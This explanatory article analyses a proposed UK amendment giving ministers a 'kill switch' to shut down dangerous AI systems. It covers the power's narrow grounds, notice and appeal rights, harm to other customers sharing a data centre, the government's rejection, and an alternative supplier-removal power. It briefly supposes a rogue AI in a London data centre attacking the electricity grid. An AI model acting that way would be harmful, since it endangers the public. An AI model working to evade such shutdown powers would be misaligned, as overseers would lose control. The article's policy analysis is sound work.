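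These grounds appear narrower than Sobel's description. He told MPs that the government could act when there was enough evidence that something would go wrong, and that the power would cover the development of superintelligent AI. But the text seems to require that a failure has already occurred in a network. This requirement would reassure data centre operators, but it could make the power useless against a system that had not yet done any damage.

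The amendment did more than the American bill's published outline to make the government explain itself. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. If officials closed a site or turned off a system to enforce the rules, the operator or provider could go to the High Court, which could cancel the measures or order compensation. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* says operators would get as much notice as possible. But the amendment requires only written notice of "the action taken" as soon as reasonably practicable, so the notice could arrive after the shutdown.

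The operator's customers have none of these rights. A data centre might hold a hospital's records and a payroll company's files as well as the dangerous AI system. If the minister closed the whole building, the hospital and the payroll company would lose their services too, and the data centre could not reopen until it had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. An order against the AI system alone would do much less harm, if the operator could isolate the system in time. The amendment would have required operators to install equipment for carrying out orders and to hold regular emergency exercises, which might have made isolating the system easier.

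In early September some members of the House of Lords called for a similar power, describing it as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). A spokesperson told the BBC that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government's opposition did not stop the proposal but made it unlikely to become law, according to the BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

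Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also doubted that the switch would help, saying that superintelligent systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. That objection is strong if the danger is a foreign superintelligence, but much weaker if it is an AI system in a London data centre that is attacking the electricity grid. Shutting that system down might prevent a blackout, even though it would not end AI misuse elsewhere.

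Some MPs who debated the same bill feared other countries' switches. On 16 June Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained that Britain's public services depended heavily on Amazon and Microsoft. She cited Washington's decision four days earlier to withdraw foreigners' access to Fable as evidence that a foreign government might interrupt such services, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). A British switch would not have restored access to Fable, and at most would have given a second government the power to cut off British customers.

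The government has proposed a different power of its own in the same bill, which would let ministers order providers of essential services to disable, remove or stop using a supplier's products if their use might endanger national security (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2026). The wording covers "goods, services or facilities", which is broad enough to include an AI model. The government would give the order to the customer, much as it told mobile operators to remove Huawei's equipment, so it would not need the supplier's cooperation.

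A minister would have to judge the order necessary and proportionate, and allow a reasonable time for each step. The minister would normally have to give reasons and, where practicable, consult the customer and the supplier. The minister could skip the reasons and the consultation on national security grounds, and could forbid the customer to reveal the order. Such a power would be useful against a model that endangered the networks of the company using it. But it would leave the model running for everyone else, so the Cabinet Office's objection to a kill switch also applies to this power.
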